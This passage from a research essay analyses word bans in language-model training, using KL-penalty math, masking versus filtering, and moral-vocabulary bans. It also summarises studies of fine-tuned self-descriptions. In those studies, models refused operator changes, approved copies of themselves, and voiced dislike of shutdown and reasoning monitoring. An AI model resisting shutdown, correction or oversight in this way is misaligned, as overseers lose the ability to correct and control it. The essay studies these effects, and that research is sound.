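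Some faults also returned or persisted. At step 25 of the counselling run, the program added a penalty for padding a suggestion with unrequested scientific explanation. It added very similar penalties at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, although it was supposed to reject duplicates. The model's output may have shifted to versions of the habit that the earlier descriptions missed, or the same habit may have persisted while the program kept describing it in new words. In the story run, the program added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

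Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They retrained it with about 15,000 extra comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of the penalised faults, and then started training a counsellor again. The retrained model also ended up rewarding bad habits. The researchers describe these as mostly different from the earlier ones, but the two lists have a lot in common. Both include stacking several questions, restating what the person said and lecturing about why something like sleep matters. One new fault was the opposite of the old long-windedness, as the counsellor ended conversations in fragments such as "Night."

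A model can drop an opening "Okay" without changing the content of its reply. But a story that contains "galactic" is probably set in space, so a penalty on that word could lead the model to write about something else.

### The ideal result of a penalty

We can work out exactly when this happens if training reaches its mathematical optimum. Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer *y* before training. The reward is $r(y) = R(y) - \lambda\, n(y)$, the ordinary reward minus a deduction of $\lambda$ for each of the $n(y)$ forbidden words. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ with the highest value of

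$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the old one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the old one,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

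where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the formula for *J*, the old model's probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

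If all answers have the same ordinary reward, it cancels out, and

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{-\lambda n(y)/\beta}$$

Each forbidden word divides an answer's probability by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, relative to an answer without any. When $\lambda$ is twice $\beta$, the factor is about 7.4. As $\lambda$ grows, answers with the word disappear and the others keep their relative proportions, so the result approaches the old model conditioned on never using the word, $\pi_0(y \mid n(y) = 0)$. This is the distribution the old model would produce if someone discarded every answer containing the word and sampled again. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse.

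### How a penalty can change the subject

Suppose a user asks for a short story and the model has two equally likely openings. Opening A starts a fantasy tale, which includes the word "goblin" 90% of the time, and opening B starts a detective story, which includes it 10% of the time.

A mask does nothing until the model is about to write "goblin". By then it has already chosen the opening, so half of the stories are still fantasy tales, only without goblins. Under a very large penalty, the model keeps the proportions of the stories that never had a goblin. Those are 10% of the fantasy tales and 90% of the detective stories, so the share of fantasy tales is

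$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

The penalty cuts fantasy tales from 50% to 10% of the output, although it does not target fantasy. A moderate penalty has a smaller effect. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ and each story uses the word "goblin" at most once, the word still appears in 27% of stories, and 32% of all stories are fantasy tales.

The two methods agree when no earlier choice affects how likely the word is. If the model only has to finish the sentence "Lying to her would be" with one word, masking "wrong" and conditioning on its absence both leave "harmful" 2.7 times as likely as "fine". Over a longer text they separate, because conditioning also takes later words into account. Let $S(y_{<t})$ be the probability that the old model, continuing from the text so far, would finish without a forbidden word. The conditioned model chooses its next token *v* with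 probability

$$\pi^*(v \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{S(y_{<t}, v)}{S(y_{<t})}$$

At the start of the story, *S* is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 after opening A, which makes A five times less likely, and rises to 0.9 after opening B. To reproduce this, a trained model has to estimate at the first word whether a goblin is likely to turn up later. A mask needs no such estimate, so a penalty that worked ideally would reach further into the computation.

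Real training only approximates this. Kojic and colleagues used no KL term at all. Korbak and colleagues explain that without one, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, losing the old model's variety. Mellum 2 didn't collapse like this, presumably because its training made small updates and stopped after 500 steps. The formula still gives a plausible reason for its much shorter answers. Long, meandering solutions are the most likely to contain "wait", so a penalty on the word favours short solutions from the start.

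The formula also treats every prompt separately, but all prompts share the same weights. In OpenAI's models, a bonus for goblins under the Nerdy prompt also affected answers without that prompt, which would not happen under the formula. A penalty works like a bonus with the sign reversed, so penalizing a word in one setting could suppress it in others.

Zhao and colleagues reduced this kind of spread with a KL term that applies where the habit isn't wanted. While they fine-tuned a model on goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", they also penalised any change in its answers when there was no system prompt:

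$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_0$ is the model before training, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, and $s_0$ means no system prompt. In a small Qwen model, the share of answers containing goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%, under the training prompt. Mixing in the original model's own answers worked about as well. Neither result directly shows that the effect of a penalty on a word would stay equally well confined to the training prompt.

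### What takes the word's place

In the ideal case, a penalty raises the probability of answers the old model could already have given, rather than creating new ones. The ordinary reward $R(y)$ partly determines which of these answers rise most, and this is probably how substitutes arise.

Suppose that before any training a model compares a software bug to a goblin in 10% of answers and to a raccoon in 5%, and uses no creature in 85%. A reward for playfulness then makes each answer with a creature five times as likely relative to answers without one. After rescaling, goblins appear in 31% of answers, raccoons in 16% and no creature in 53%. If the developer adds a very large penalty on "goblin" and keeps the playfulness reward, the word disappears but raccoons rise to 23%. If the developer removes the playfulness reward instead, goblins and raccoons would ideally return to their original 10%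 and 5%.

This may be why OpenAI found a whole family of creatures. It may also explain why penalties had to keep changing in the counselling experiment, where the reward model kept rewarding the qualities that had produced the earlier faults. Substitution can also occur in a model's reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising particular strings there can lead the model to use other strings while solving the task in the same way.

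### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering training data can shift what a model writes about, just as a penalty does. Suppose a developer collects the old model's stories, deletes those with goblins and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The remaining stories follow $\pi_0(y \mid n(y) = 0)$, so a model that learns this distribution perfectly writes fantasy only 10% of the time. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects the two methods more generally, by pairing reinforcement learning with a KL term to fine-tuning that weights examples by their reward. A filter is the simplest such weighting, giving kept examples a weight of 1 and dropped examples a weight of 0.

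A filter can also delete whole topics. If the only answer to a question contains the forbidden word, the filter removes both the question and the answer from the training data. The model may then keep using the word when answering such questions because it has learned nothing new about them. Legitimate uses are also a problem, since an answer to a question about pigeons needs to mention pigeons, and OpenAI doesn't explain how its filter treated such cases.

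Rewriting can avoid the change of subject. An editor can turn the goblin into an imp or a thief and leave the rest of the fantasy tale alone, so the share of fantasy tales stays at 50%. But the editor might drop the fantasy setting whenever a replacement is awkward. Rewriting also introduces the editor's own vocabulary, which can have side effects.

| Method | Fantasy tales | What happens where a goblin would have appeared |
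|---|---|---|
| No ban | 50% | The goblin appears |
| Mask | 50% | The model continues with whatever tokens are left |
| Very large penalty with a KL term, ideal case | 10% | The model mostly tells a different kind of story |
| Filtering the old model's stories | 10% | The model mostly tells a different kind of story |
| Careful rewriting | 50% | The model uses the kind of replacement the editor chose |

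Counting forbidden words can't distinguish these outcomes, because all four methods can bring the count close to zero. A developer would have to give the old and trained models the same prompts, then compare the trained model's answers with all of the old model's answers and with only those that lack the word. A mix of subjects that matches the full set means training changed the wording and kept the subjects, while a match with the restricted set means training moved the model away from subjects where the word was likely. JetBrains could run the same comparison on length. If the unpenalised Mellum 2's answers without "wait" were already about 2,900 characters long, conditioning alone would explain why the penalised model's answers became so short.

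## Fine-tuning a model's statements about itself

In the experiments with swear words, bird names and goblins, any change in how a model described itself was a side effect that researchers barely measured. Other researchers have directly trained models' statements about themselves to see what else changes.

### Five answers to what "I" refers to

Suppose an operator deletes a model's weights and gives its task to another model with the same goal. Whether the first model has survived depends on what its "I" refers to. This is why Hao and Ho include judgments about survival in their definition of self-conception.

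Hao and Ho trained models on five accounts of the self. In one, "I" refers to the model's weights, so the model survives as long as a copy of them exists. In another, it refers to a single running process, or instance, and a second process with the same memories counts as a different self. The other three identify the model with its family (the whole series of past and future versions), its goal, or its stable preferences.

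The researchers wrote 100 questions about what the self is, what counts as the same self, what it survives and what ends it. A Claude model paraphrased each question 11 times, for a total of 1,200, and another Claude model answered every question according to each of the five accounts. A final check was meant to ensure that the dialogues only described what the model was, and did not express preferences, intentions or value judgments, or claim consciousness. They then used LoRA to fine-tune five open-weight models on each account, producing 25 models.

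In the main test, an operator proposes a change, such as installing new weights and deleting every copy of the old ones, and asks the model to approve or decline. Hao and Ho report that training made models more likely to refuse changes that would end what they had learned to identify with. The increase was 52 percentage points for the instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal.

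These figures seem to be the gap between the models trained on one account and the average of those trained on the other four, rather than changes from the untrained models. Calculating that gap from the refusal rates in the paper's appendix gives roughly the same figures. The table averages the refusal rates over the five models.

| % of proposals refused | Delete weights | End process | Retire family | Replace goal | Replace preferences |
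|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53 | 29 | 39 | 69 | 97 |
| "I" = weights | 71 | 11 | 52 | 52 | 74 |
| "I" = instance | 59 | 62 | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| "I" = family | 5 | 3 | 82 | 33 | 41 |
| "I" = goal | 11 | 4 | 38 | 69 | 64 |
| "I" = preferences | 23 | 9 | 71 | 76 | 91 |

Compared with the untrained models, refusals rose by 43 points for the family, about 32 for the instance and 18 for the weights. They didn't change for the goal, and they fell by 6 for preferences, where the untrained models already refused almost every time. The untrained averages are unreliable because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to answer before training. It reached a decision about its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

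Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 off-diagonal cases, which concern things a model did not learn to identify with. This suggests that the content of the training mattered, because refusals should have risen in every column if any training on statements about "I" made a model more protective of itself. Models that identified with their family let the operator delete their weights 95% of the time, which makes sense because a family survives the loss of one member's weights.

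The pattern has exceptions. Models that identified with a single instance also became more protective of their weights, family and goal. Models trained on the instance or on preferences defended their goal more often than models that identified with the goal did. So the evidence for a specific effect is good for the weights, instance and family, but weak for the goal.

A second scenario gives a clearer result for the weights. The model chooses three of six components to carry over to a new deployment and ranks them. Untrained models put their exact weights first about 5% of the time, compared with 90% for models that identified with their weights.

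Hao and Ho are most concerned about copying. Untrained models approved a redundant copy of themselves 15% of the time. After training, this rose to between 42% and 53% for every account except the instance, where it was 24%. But nearly all of the untrained models' approvals came from Gemma, whose rate then fell from 69% to 12% or less, while the other four models approved copies more often.

The models that identified with their family, goal or preferences also chose to train a successor as a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers, compared with 4% for untrained models. Hao and Ho say this goes against the operator's instruction, but the scenario they published lets the model choose.

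These are all answers to hypothetical questions, from models that Hao and Ho trained only once on each account. They show that a purely descriptive account of the self can change a model's answers about what it would choose, but not that the model would act that way.

### Claiming to be conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it says it is conscious and has feelings, while still identifying as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention.

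The trained model's answers sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also expressed dislike of having its reasoning monitored, a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy, and the view that it deserved moral consideration. The attitudes they expressed to having a body and to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) didn't clearly change. When a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on surveillance. It acted in line with its stated preferences only when prompted to, and the researchers never saw it sabotage a task.

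The researchers also trained several controls. One copy learned to say that it was running on a toaster, and its preferences didn't differ significantly from those of the original GPT-4.1, so training a model to say something odd about itself isn't enough to cause the shift. Another copy learned to claim that it was a conscious human, and it behaved somewhat differently from the copy that claimed to be a conscious AI.

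Another control model was fine-tuned to say that it was not conscious. This control is the closest to a model trained to say "I have no moral views". But GPT-4.1 already denied being conscious before the fine-tuning, so the control can't show what happens when a model learns a new denial.

A commenter on the researchers' post suggested that the fine-tuned model's preferences weren't new. The commenter asked the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad it would be to treat a conscious AI in each of the 20 ways. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the results for the fine-tuned model. The test, which the commenter called low-effort, used only one answer to one prompt.

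If the result holds up, fine-tuning mostly gave GPT-4.1 a new premise, that it is a conscious AI. The model already rated deleting a conscious AI's weights as bad, so this premise would give it a reason to object to the deletion of its own. Hao and Ho's results fit the same explanation, because a model that takes itself to be its weights has an obvious reason to object to their deletion. Training a model to make a statement about itself can thus lead it to conclusions that appear in none of the training examples, whereas banning a word doesn't give it a premise of this kind.

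Chua and colleagues found weaker shifts in the same directions in two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Another commenter pointed out that DeepSeek showed almost no effect in most of the longer conversations about safety research, and doubted that the published error bars covered all the random variation. It is therefore uncertain how far the shift extends beyond GPT-4.1.

### The same weights with a different self-description

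Chua and colleagues also gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt that told it to act as if it were conscious. This generally shifted its preferences in the same directions as fine-tuning had, but much more strongly. In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that were written in its own style and covered consciousness at greater length. These had a larger effect than the original examples, though apparently still a smaller one than the prompt.

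A model's description of itself can change even if its weights don't. A prompt can change it more than fine-tuning does, at least while the prompt is in the context.

Even a prompt that doesn't assign a role can have this effect. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights each question 25 times. The model said no 23 times when asked whether it was conscious, but yes 19 times when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. It said yes 9 times when told to answer in one word without hedging, although that instruction favours neither answer. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with walks by the river and birdsong.

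Removing the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, had a larger effect than any of Šekrst's rewordings, and most of the trained self-description disappeared. Larger assistants have had much more training in describing themselves, so their answers may be more stable.

### What else changes

Training a model to deny that it has a mind might also affect what it says about other minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small, older models to rate how much of a mind various things have. They then removed an internal direction associated with refusals, to approximate the models without safety training, and repeated the questions. In a third condition, they left that direction in place and added one associated with claiming to be conscious.

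| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

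Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes a model attribute less mind to itself, to animals and to other non-human things, but not to humans. The ratings are consistent with this. However, a model without its refusal direction is not the same as a model that never had safety training, and removing the direction may also make the model more agreeable in general.

In the third condition, every rating was between about 6.8 and 7.5, including those for machines. The added direction may have pushed all the ratings towards 7, in which case the rating for humans stayed the same only because it was already near 7.

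A comparison of Llama 3 8B before and after instruction training avoids this problem. The angle between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for attributing minds widened from 100 to 110 degrees, which suggests that the trained model represents attributing a mind as slightly more like complying with a harmful request. The angle didn't change significantly for questions about physical properties such as durability. The effect is small. Kim and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether a model's view of itself causes the change in its view of animals.

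Reinforcement learning can also change self-descriptions. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, asked five small models questions such as "Do you fear death?" and rewarded answers that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. For comparison, they trained other copies with the sign of the reward reversed, which made those copies more machine-like. They ran each kind of training five times per model.

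The models trained to express feelings did better than those trained to sound mechanical on questions designed to make them agree with the user, but worse on a test of truthfulness. Ishikawa and colleagues compared the two trained versions with each other, so expressing feelings may have made a model less truthful, or learning to sound mechanical may have made it more truthful. In either case, a developer who trains a model to describe itself differently should also test it on subjects unrelated to the model.

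### When a ban becomes a claim

Unlike a word ban, which trains a model to avoid saying something, these studies trained models to say something about themselves. The prompt for Lita, the AI companion, contained both kinds of instruction: a list of banned expressions and a description of Lita as a casual child.

In fine-tuning, the difference depends on how someone rewrites the examples. Suppose the original answer is "I think this is wrong".

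| Rewritten answer | What it implies about the speaker |
|---|---|
| "I think this would hurt her" | The speaker has a view and gives it |
| "This would hurt her" | Nothing in particular |
| "Many people would object to this" | The speaker may or may not have a view |
| "I don't judge other people's choices" | The speaker makes no such judgments |
| "I have no moral views" | The speaker has no views to express |

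The last two rewrites turn the ban into a claim the model makes about itself. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, so these rewrites directly train the model to make that claim. The first three only train it to describe the act in different words.

If the second and third rewrites replaced every "I think" in the data, they could still indirectly lead the model to stop talking like someone with opinions. But a speaker who keeps their moral views private could write the same answers as a speaker who has none, so the examples don't favour either self-description. Examples containing "I have no moral views" do favour one, because a speaker who has moral views could say that only by lying or by mistake.

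Nobody has established how many such sentences it takes to change a model's self-conception. Chua and colleagues used 600 examples and Hao and Ho used 1,200 per account, but all of them were about the model itself. If an editing model put a disclaimer into 5% of 2,000 rewritten answers, the data would contain 100 such claims among 1,900 other answers. To be safe, a developer could adapt Hao and Ho's check and have a model flag every rewritten sentence that describes what "I" am, have or want.

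A reinforcement-learning penalty can lead a chat model to make a claim about itself even if nobody wrote one for it, because chat models already know many disclaimers. Šekrst searched for "as an AI language model" in the data behind the models she studied. The phrase never appeared in the Pile, a large collection of text from before chatbots were common. It appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection, but 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2.

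Suppose a model answers a moral question with "wrong" 60% of the time, condemns the act in other words 30% of the time, and says it has no moral views 10% of the time. If the ordinary reward treats all these answers equally, a very large penalty on "wrong" ideally leaves the other two in their original proportions, so the disclaimer rises from 10% to 25% of answers. A mask would leave it at about 10% if the model settles on the disclaimer in its opening words, before it could write "wrong". The penalty would therefore reinforce a statement the model makes about itself, even though it applies only to a word.

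The closest existing evidence on the effects of a trained denial comes from *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026). DeTure asked 115 models what creative-writing prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment, had them respond to it, and then asked about their experience of writing. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of 4,595 conversations. Those that did were about four to six times as likely to deny having experiences later in the conversation.

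DeTure argues that the training behind these denials removes words but leaves the concepts. As evidence, DeTure cites models that denied having preferences but still chose themes such as thresholds, erasure and libraries of unwritten prompts, and reads these themes as disguised writing about consciousness. But the analysis covers 100 prompts from models that made the denial, with no matching analysis of models that didn't. Such themes are also common in literary fiction.

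However, models that denied having preferences chose prompts about consciousness 30.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the others, so their choice of subject may have changed too. Part of the gap could be a difference in vocabulary, because the classifier also counted prompts that merely contained certain words. The models also differ in many ways besides their training in denial. To separate the effects, someone would have to train copies of one model, some to avoid a word and others to deny having the views that word expresses, and then ask them all the same questions about themselves.

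### Is it only role-play?

A model fine-tuned to say "I am my weights" may have only learned to play a part. The models' answers about deletion don't refute this, because a model playing a part could also work out what its character would choose. In the comments on the post by Chua and colleagues, one reader argued that the training text already contains a familiar conscious AI character, who wants autonomy and fears being switched off, and that fine-tuning merely selects it. The much stronger effect of a role-play prompt fits that view.

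However, a model can have a self-conception in the sense used here without being sincere or having experiences. If the ordinary assistant is itself a character, as the persona explanation holds, calling the new self-description a role doesn't make it less important. The practical question is when the model stops playing the role. A prompted role can end when the prompt is gone, but Hao and Ho's models kept to their new accounts of themselves under ordinary system prompts that didn't mention those accounts.

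The objection is stronger against treating these statements as reports of the model's internal state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a test on a Qwen model with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained to stop the model from denying feelings. The researchers altered the model's activations to produce a state associated with pain, then asked what it noticed. With one wording of the question, it reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, even when they had altered nothing. It never named pain, although a simple classifier could tell the pain state from a sadness state at least 98% of the time. The training had changed the model's answers but had not made them match its internal state.

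Šekrst concludes that when a model makes a statement because it was trained to, the statement isn't evidence of its own truth, whether it is an affirmation or a denial. A model trained to say "I have no moral views" may therefore still represent acts as wrong, and those representations may influence its advice. To find out, researchers would have to measure its activations and choices.

Researchers could test how stable a model's trained self-description is by varying the situation, as Šekrst did. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on the description and give another copy the same description in a prompt, then ask both to drop any character, to write a diary and to answer in one word. If the fine-tuned copy keeps the description where the prompted copy abandons it, the training has produced something more stable than a role assigned for one conversation.

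## Moral words as the banned vocabulary

Philosophers who want people to give up moral language call themselves moral abolitionists. *Moral Damages* (Morris, 2024) bases the position on error theory and on the claim that believing in morality does people more harm than good. Error theory holds that all moral statements are false because they refer to properties, such as wrongness, that don't exist. Abolitionists need both claims, because a false belief could still be useful, and some error theorists keep using moral language for that reason.

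Morris's first example is the speech in which Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, announced gun restrictions after the Christchurch shootings of 2019. She set out the facts, gave a date for the new law and said it was in the national interest, with almost no moral argument. Parliament passed the law within a month. Morris says moral arguments about freedom delay such laws in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be good evidence that morality does harm, but the speech illustrates how an abolitionist might talk. Morris concedes that the speech may still have prompted moral thoughts in its audience.

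In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)* (2010), Joel Marks says he wants to drop moral words instead of redefining them because old words keep their old associations. In *Why Abolition?* (2022), he suggests that people could say "We don't want dogs to be kicked" instead of "It is wrong to kick dogs".

Marks, though, says his main target is moral attitudes rather than vocabulary. Another abolitionist, Richard Garner, argues in *Morality* (2011) that banning "good", "bad", "right", "wrong" and "ought" is useless because they have too many harmless uses. He objects to any word used to imply values independent of what people want. A developer who only wants a model to describe consequences doesn't have to accept this philosophy, but Garner's point about harmless uses applies to the developer's word list too.

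### Drawing up the list

| Word | Moral use | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | "It's wrong to read her messages" | "the wrong answer" |
| right | "You did the right thing" | "Take the next right turn" |
| should | "You should apologise" | "The train should arrive by noon" |
| good | "She is a good person" | "a good map" |

Each moral word is typically the same token in its moral and nonmoral uses, so a mask blocks both. It would block the word "should" in Marks's own manifesto, where he writes that if morality doesn't exist, people "should" believe that simply because it is true. He explains that he means a standard of knowledge, not a moral one.

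Another language model could judge each use in context, either to assign penalties during reinforcement learning or to pick out sentences for rewriting. This judging model would still need a rule for words such as "cruel", which philosophers call thick terms because they describe an act and condemn it at once. The restricted model can go on condemning people if "cruel" is left off the list, but if the word is banned, it has to write something like "he enjoyed hurting her", and most readers will still condemn him.

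Even a complete list of moral words would not stop a model from moralising. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) defines moralising as an argument that links moral values to an explicit or implicit demand. "Your partner trusts you, so put the phone down" fits this definition but contains no word a developer would think to ban. Unlike a list of tokens, a judge model could apply the definition.

### One question under four bans

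Suppose a developer bans the words "wrong", "right", "should", "ought", "moral" and "ethical" from an assistant's output. A user writes, "My partner left their phone unlocked. Should I read their messages?" Without the ban, a typical assistant might answer, "It would be wrong to read them without asking. You should talk to your partner first."

The answers below are predictions based on how each method works, not results from an experiment.

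| Method | Probable answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time ban | "It would be a breach of your partner's privacy. You need to talk to them first." | The answer starts as before, and the likeliest remaining words fill each gap. |
| Instruction ban | "If you read them, your partner may find out and trust you less. Asking them directly avoids that risk." | The instruction can influence the whole answer, which may become more cautious. |
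| Supervised fine-tuning | "Your partner probably expects those messages to stay private, and reading them could damage their trust." | The answer copies the style of whoever rewrote the training examples. |
| Reinforcement-learning penalty | "What makes you want to look? If something has changed between you, it may help to talk about that." | Questions rarely contain a forbidden word, so the penalty favours them over verdicts. |

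The mask might also sometimes replace "wrong" with "understandable", which reverses the advice. The model might use "should" despite the instruction, because the question makes that word likely in the answer. Fine-tuning or a penalty could teach the model to claim that it has no moral views. The prediction for the penalty is the least certain, since the ordinary reward may favour direct advice strongly enough to prevent the change of subject.

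None of the four answers recommends reading the messages or contains a banned word, so they can't show whether the model still represents reading the messages as wrong.

### Attention heads for every kind of judgment

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the attention heads that change a model's moral answers and tested whether those heads are specific to morality. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

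To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. One moral pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involve norms of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. A third group describes better and worse things, such as harvests, without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed, of which 80 were moral, 107 were about other norms and 40 were descriptive.

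The researchers gave the phrases to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They tested each phrase twice, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone, each time after two example sentences, one ending in "good" and the other in "bad". A model's score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

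They then ran the model on the worse phrase of each pair while copying in one head's output from the better phrase. If $e_{ih}$ is the resulting change in the score for pair *i* and head *h*, the head's share of the effect is

$$s_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

Without dividing by the total, almost any head would seem specific to moral prompts, because nearly every head had larger effects on them than on the original control prompts.

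For each model, Liga and colleagues had already picked ten heads that strongly affected the answers to a different set of moral prompts. They divided these heads' average share on the new moral pairs by their average share on the pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would mean the heads specialise in morality. Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (uncertainty range 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore contribute about as much to judgments about other norms, such as forgetting the tent, as to moral judgments, such as condemning someone for mocking a child.

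The models also depend on these heads. Replacing the ten heads' output with its average removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, both on moral pairs and on pairs about other norms. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1%. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions, the ten heads accounted for 37% to 39% of the gap between acceptable and unacceptable acts.

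The models still have information about which kind of norm applies. When prompts ended in "is a matter of", each model gave the highest probability to the annotators' category in 81% to 92% of cases. In the eight models with up to 3 billion weights, Liga and colleagues used a method related to the logit lens to find the direction in the activations associated with moral words. Removing that direction at one layer, or swapping it for the direction of another norm, weakened the preference for the better phrase of a moral pair by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Preferences on the other pairs weakened less or not at all. So most of the preference remains when the model loses this information that the judgment is a moral one.

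These experiments used sentence fragments without the chat format, and the models answered with single words, so they show little about how a chat assistant gives advice. The result was also weaker when the models had to choose between the two phrases, presented as options A and B. They picked the better one about 90% of the time, but removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Some models may therefore choose without relying much on the heads they use to produce words like "wrong".

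### Where moral content appears

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied where moral content can be read in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over scenarios about it and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios, including some that broke only social conventions. They then tested whether the resulting directions could separate Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

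All five directions separated the posts better than chance in all seven base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, though some did so only slightly. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for care separated posts much better after instruction training, while in Qwen2.5 7B all five got worse. Training unrelated to banning words can therefore change how clearly moral content shows up.

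The sparse-autoencoder features that best matched the moral directions were in different layers in different model families. In the Llama models, they were in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 19. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were in early and late layers, and in a larger Qwen3 model, they were mostly in the last layers. Pushing the activations along the moral directions also shifted, as expected, the models' responses to a questionnaire about moral concerns in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

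### What a ban would probably leave in place

A mask leaves all of this moral content intact at the first blocked word. An instruction may also leave much of it intact, if the instruction takes effect as late as in the model Rana studied. Training only the last five layers, as Antislop did for Gemma, couldn't alter moral content in the middle layers of a Llama model, but it might alter the late layers of the larger Qwen3 model, where that content is clearest.

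Training that changes every layer could remove the judgment itself, but the findings of Liga and colleagues suggest that this is unlikely to happen by accident. If the same heads help a model judge cruelty, carelessness and bad evidence, damaging them would also make the model worse at assessing plans and arguments, which the ordinary reward or the other training examples would normally discourage. Lowering the scores of a few words is a smaller change that meets the ban equally well. The information that a matter is moral may be easier to lose, because removing it takes away only a few per cent of the verdict.

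This argument is an inference from models without any ban, and the ten heads account for only part of those models' judgments. Training could also leave the judgment in place but stop it from influencing advice.

If a user asks about reading a partner's messages, a model that can't use moral words will probably give a prudential reason instead of a moral one, calling it "risky" rather than "wrong". The advice is the same in most cases. But if the user adds that the partner will never find out, the answer should change unless it is also based on the partner's privacy. A developer could learn more from this follow-up than from counting banned words.

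### An experiment with all four bans

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that trains a model to avoid moral vocabulary. The nearest one, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the winners earned a higher reward. Its use of "must", "should" and similar words rose by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of one after adjusting for answer length.

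The model's moral judgment didn't improve along with its vocabulary. Although its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas changed with the order of the options less often (6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%), it sided with the narrator of a personal conflict almost as often as before, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Training also changed many other features of the writing, so these results don't isolate the effect of moral words, and removing such words may not have the opposite effect of adding them.

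A direct test would apply each of the four bans to the same open model with the same word list. Every ban needs a control ban on equally common words with no moral meaning, because even Jehu-Appiah's ban on filler words raised scores on ethical dilemmas.

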